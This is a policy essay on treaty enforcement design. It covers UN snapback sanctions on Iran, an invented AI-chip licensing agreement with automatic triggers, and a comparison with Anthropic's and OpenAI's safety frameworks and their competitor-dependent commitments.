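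The question the Council votes on is unusual. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member (Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States).

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal** | Impose sanctions | Keep sanctions lifted |
| **Effect of one veto** | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| **Effect of fewer than nine votes in favour** | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
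| **Who has to build a majority** | Iran's accusers | Iran's defenders |

Russia could therefore veto new sanctions on Iran but not the return of the old ones. The deal also had its own dispute procedure, in which a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board could consider a complaint over about 35 days. With the Council's 30 days added, a participant could restore sanctions a little over two months after its first complaint.

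### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 but gave notice under Resolution 2231 on 20 August 2020. It pointed out that the resolution named it as a participant and did not provide for removing participants. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, including Britain and France, rejected the notice. They argued that a country that had publicly ended its participation was no longer a participant.

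The American reading had some support in the text, but it would have let the United States keep a right under the nuclear deal after giving up its duties. Washington probably would not have accepted the same argument from Iran. The Security Council's presidents declined to put a resolution to a vote. On 19 September 2020 the United States declared that UN sanctions had returned automatically, but almost every other government carried on as before. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

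The drafters had removed the veto over the return of sanctions, but governments could still refuse to recognise the notice that started the countdown to their return. Nobody had the authority to decide whether the notice was valid. Drafters can avoid part of this problem by stating whether a party that leaves an agreement keeps the right to trigger its remedies.

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and their notice had much wider support:

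| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| **28 August** | The three governments notify the Council of significant non-performance |
| **19 September** | A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted gets four votes, with nine against and two abstentions |
| **26 September** | A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months fails by the same margin |
| **28 September** | The sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time |
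| **18 October** | Resolution 2231 would have expired if nobody had used snapback |

Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the deal's limit, which was strong evidence of non-performance. The three governments had offered to delay snapback if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They judged that Iran had not met these conditions.

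Russia and China argued that the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure, and had lost the right to complain about Iran by breaking their own promises to lift sanctions. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020. The resolution's text favours them on this point, because it only "encourages" participants to use that procedure first. The second objection is more serious, because under a general legal principle a party should not benefit from an agreement it is breaking. But the resolution does not require the notifying state to have kept its own commitments. If it did, Iran's defenders could have blocked almost any notice by disputing whether that state had kept them.

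### Sanctions without monitors

The restored measures included a panel of independent experts to investigate violations and report to the Council. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reported that the Council went a full year without any experts because it must appoint them by consensus and its members could not agree.

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. The next day, Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the two countries were resisting efforts to revive the committee that oversees the sanctions. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate. Eleven members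 voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

The Russian delegation said that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had no legal basis to hold the meeting, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The panel's mandate ran out on 26 September. The veto did not lift the sanctions themselves, according to i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026).

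This weakens the remedy through administration. The Europeans and the United States hold that every government still has a legal duty to apply the sanctions, but no UN panel checks whether governments comply. Russia had used the same method before. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, recalled that Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea in 2024, after that panel had documented Russia's own violations. The sanctions on North Korea also stayed in force.

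Resolution 2231 reversed the effect of a veto for the sanctions, so they returned without agreement. It did not do the same for monitoring, because the experts needed consensus to start work and an ordinary vote, which could be vetoed, to continue. A better design would protect monitoring in the same way as the sanctions. For instance, the expert panel's mandate could continue unless the Council voted to end it, and the UN Secretary-General could appoint the experts if the Council had not done so within 60 days.

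### Why snapback is a poor answer to quiet erosion

The legal threshold for snapback is low, since one participant only has to believe that a failure is significant, but in practice the notifying state must also persuade other governments to apply the sanctions. The 2020 attempt failed because most of them were not persuaded. A licensing office that has become slightly more generous every year is harder to explain to a foreign ministry than a uranium stock 40 times the limit.

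Snapback is also all or nothing. In February and November 2016, inspectors found that Iran had slightly more heavy water, which some reactors use, than the 130 tonnes the deal envisaged. The second excess was about 100 kg. No participant was going to bring back six resolutions over that, and Iran dealt with it by shipping heavy water abroad. A government that expects snapback to be the only penalty can work out how much it can get away with before others use it. Restoring only some of the sanctions would also have been difficult, because Iran had said in advance that it would treat their return "in whole or in part" as grounds to stop carrying out the deal.

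The right to use snapback may also expire. The Europeans had to give notice by mid-September 2025 to be sure that the 30 days would end before the resolution expired. They had to choose between acting while talks were still possible and losing the remedy for good. Erosion usually takes years to become visible in the data, so a party that weakens a commitment slowly has a fair chance of outlasting a remedy with a fixed end date.

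The most serious problem for an overseer is the loss of evidence. On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void after the sanctions returned. Iran had already cut inspectors' access sharply in 2021 and again after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, so snapback was not the main cause of the inspectors' difficulties. But an overseer trying to detect gradual change needs continuous data, and a remedy that gives the other side a reason to cut off that data makes detection harder.

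Snapback therefore works best as a last resort against an open and serious failure. Its main idea, that inaction should lead to the stricter result, can still be useful on a smaller scale.

### Designs that act earlier

Resolution 2231 set two opposite defaults for what happened if the Security Council did not act. Sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. But when the nuclear deal's joint commission recommended allowing a sale of nuclear equipment to Iran, the recommendation took effect unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days. A single permanent member could therefore use its veto either to bring back all the sanctions or to protect any recommended sale.

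The same choice arises in ordinary administration, where people who want to keep an exception must act to renew it if it has an expiry date. A date is not enough by itself, because a manager can keep renewing his own waivers, as NASA's booster manager did for six flights.

A second design makes permission to carry on an activity depend on submitting data about it. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, a country that fails to submit its annual trade reports for three years in a row without good reason can face a recommendation that other countries stop trading listed species with it. Nobody has to prove that the country allowed illegal trade. This design works particularly well when a party stops performing a duty, because it then usually has no report to send.

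Graduated steps make the response proportionate. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can first offer help to a country that has missed its targets, then issue a caution, and finally suspend some of its rights under the treaty. Starting with help is sensible because the country may lack money or staff, and because other governments are then less reluctant to raise a small failure. But the steps need deadlines. Guatemala and the United States spent years on consultation and an enforcement plan, and the workers' court orders still went unenforced.

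### An invented chip agreement

Suppose Country F designs AI chips and Country G manufactures and exports them. F's law requires exporters to get a licence from F for any chip based on F's designs. F agrees to accept G's licences in place of its own for sales to Country X, so G's exporters don't have to apply twice. In return, G promises to refuse sales with a significant risk of military use, to visit buyers after delivery and to send F its licensing data every quarter.

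F can withdraw its recognition without G's help, so the remedy does not depend on the country that has broken the rule. The agreement links it to three numerical triggers:

| Trigger | Automatic result | How G might game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data more than 30 days late** | F stops recognising new licences for orders above 1,000 chips until the data arrive | Sends an incomplete file on time | A file with blanks counts as late |
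| **More than 5% of the quarter's chips exported under exceptions** | New exceptions need F's consent in the next quarter | Renames the exceptions, or exports more ordinary chips to lower the percentage | Any sale without a risk assessment counts as an exception; a cap of 5,000 chips also applies |
| **Fewer than 80% of due visits completed, two quarters in a row** | F recognises new licences only for buyers that G has visited | Visits the easy sites, or counts phone calls | F chooses a quarter of the sites and can send an observer |

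G's first year might look like this:

| Quarter | Chips exported | Under exceptions | Visits made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100,000 | 4,000 (4%) | 36 of 40 | None |
| **2** | 110,000 | 9,000 (8.2%) | 33 of 40 | New exceptions need F's consent |
| **3** | 120,000 | 3,000 (2.5%) reported; 11,000 (9.2%) on F's count | 30 of 40 | Consent still needed; F asks about the visits |
| **4** | No data | No data | No data | After 30 days, F stops recognising licences for large orders |

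In the second quarter, G could have lowered the share of excepted chips to 5% without reducing their number, 9,000, by exporting 180,000 chips instead of 110,000. A percentage limit alone would have rewarded G for selling more to Country X, so the agreement also has a cap.

In the third quarter, G reported only the 3,000 exceptions that F had agreed to. But it had also created a "fast-track licence" and used it to export 8,000 chips without assessing the risk. F found these exports in a sample of files and counted them as exceptions. G would have passed if the agreement had defined an exception by its name instead of its effect.

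When the fourth quarter's data do not arrive, F does not need to work out whether G is hiding something or has had a computer failure. G can restore recognition by sending the file. If it has not done so after 90 days, F stops recognising any new licences, and after 180 days either side may suspend the agreement. G's duties to keep records and admit observers continue throughout, including during suspension, so F does not lose its evidence by using its remedy. G could still refuse, but it would then be openly breaching a separate duty.

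The two-quarter rule for visits guards against bad luck. If G has an 85% chance of completing each of its 40 visits in a quarter, it will fall below 80% by chance in about one quarter out of seven. If quarters are independent, the chance of this happening in two given consecutive quarters is only about 2%.

G also needs protection from F, whose chip companies might profit when G's exports stop. A three-person panel could rule on any disputed trigger within 20 days. It would only have to decide whether a file was late or a share was above 5%, which is much easier than judging whether G had acted in good faith.

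These measures would still miss some gaming. A buyer could split an order for 5,000 chips into six smaller orders to stay below the 1,000-chip threshold, so F should add up a year's orders from companies with the same owner. G could also keep its exceptions just below the cap, exporting almost 20,000 chips a year without a risk assessment and never setting off a trigger. F therefore needs the right to read some of the files even when the numbers look fine.

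None of the triggers measures whether G's risk assessments are sound. If G's officials write "low risk" on every file, G can export as many chips as it likes and still meet all three conditions. F could send G mock applications to test for this, but if G's answers differ from F's, the result should be consultation rather than an automatic penalty, because two careful offices can disagree about the same buyer.

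### What AI safety frameworks have instead

Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's gives outsiders a way to restore a safeguard the company has relaxed. California's SB 53 allows fines, but only the Attorney General can seek them. The other remedies are mostly internal.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to investigate staff reports of possible noncompliance and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The board receives quarterly updates on these reports and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The company may also tell the public, but does not have to. The policy sets no consequence for a particular breach, so a late or missing safety measure does not automatically delay a model.

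At other companies, it is less clear who could order a delay. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Public attention is the counterpart of Iklé's "world opinion", and Amodei argues that it is stronger than people think. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, but competition for staff plausibly has some effect. That competition can only affect practices that recruits know about. A company could probably sample fewer of its internal logs quietly without the risk to its reputation that comes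 with dropping a published pledge.

### Terms that depend on competitors

Both companies have also written terms that make their duties depend on what rivals do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not survive.

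Anthropic's terms are in Appendix A of its policy. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that the company concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must do | What prevents or ends the duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model** | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
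| **Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument** | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so | One such competitor cannot make the argument, or the evidence is unclear |
| **Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, available at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |

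These scenarios leave a large gap. If one rival is close behind and careless, neither duty to delay applies, although that is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has no duty to do so.

The appendix may already matter because it covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the company's November finding on its research threshold rested on expected future models. According to Zinner, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". The first scenario requires the company to have a clear lead as well as a highly capable model. CA23 (2026) predicted in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic would end up less than a month ahead.

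Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable ones. The waiting period is experimental, but it does not depend on what rivals do, and an embedded evaluator could check it by comparing the date training ended with the date the model was first used for that research.

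#### The argument for

Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, so a company's promise that ignores what the others do can make things worse. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Suppose a careful company and a careless one each serve half the market. Per unit of market share, the careful company creates 1 unit of risk and the careless one creates 5, so the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5, or 3. If the careful company stops serving the market and all its customers switch to the careless one, the total rises to 5. If none of them switch, it falls to 2.5. The total stays at 3 if one in five of them switch.

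The argument therefore depends on how fully rivals would replace the company that stops. It is weaker for a leading developer, because rivals cannot immediately build what the leader can, and the leader's pause might slow everyone. Anthropic's first scenario reflects this by requiring delay when the company is clearly ahead.

Conditional duties are also normal in international law. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties exists because it would be unreasonable to hold one party to limits that the other has abandoned. An unconditional promise gives little assurance if a company will drop it under pressure, as the end of Anthropic's earlier pause commitment showed.

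#### The argument against

Snapback tightens the restrictions on a party that fails to perform. OpenAI's clause instead lets OpenAI relax its own protections when another company fails to protect the public. The clause imposes no penalty on the company that failed, and the public can end up with weaker protection from both companies.

Article 60 is an imperfect precedent for this. A treaty party that suspends performance is responding to another party's broken promise to it. An AI company may never have received a promise from its rival, and the people protected by the company's safeguards have not broken any promise.

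Such terms can also spread a low standard without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose three companies' safeguards score 90, 80 and 40, and the first two companies have clauses letting them drop to five points above the weakest rival. Both can then fall to 45. OpenAI's other conditions, particularly the one about overall risk, are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index called such competitor-dependent conditions a "moving goalpost".

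The defaults also differ, since sanctions on Iran returned if the Security Council was divided, whereas Anthropic has no duty under Appendix A to delay if the evidence about competitors is unclear. Anthropic also judges the evidence about both its rivals' progress and its own models' abilities, even though a delay would disadvantage it.

The critics are right about the incentives, but their argument does not show that a company would keep an unconditional promise in a race. A company could keep the flexibility to relax a requirement but add a snapback. It would name the rival and the missing safeguard, publish its evidence, and have an outside evaluator confirm it. After 90 days, the original requirement would return unless the company made the case again. This would make the lower standard temporary and visible, though a company could still lower its standards in response to a reckless rival.

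A law that bound every developer would remove much of the need for such terms. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI favours combining collective action among developers with government measures to help them monitor and coordinate with one another, and promises detailed proposals on pacing later.

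The details of a pause in AI development will matter more than agreement in principle. In July, the Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all supported the option of slowing or pausing, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.
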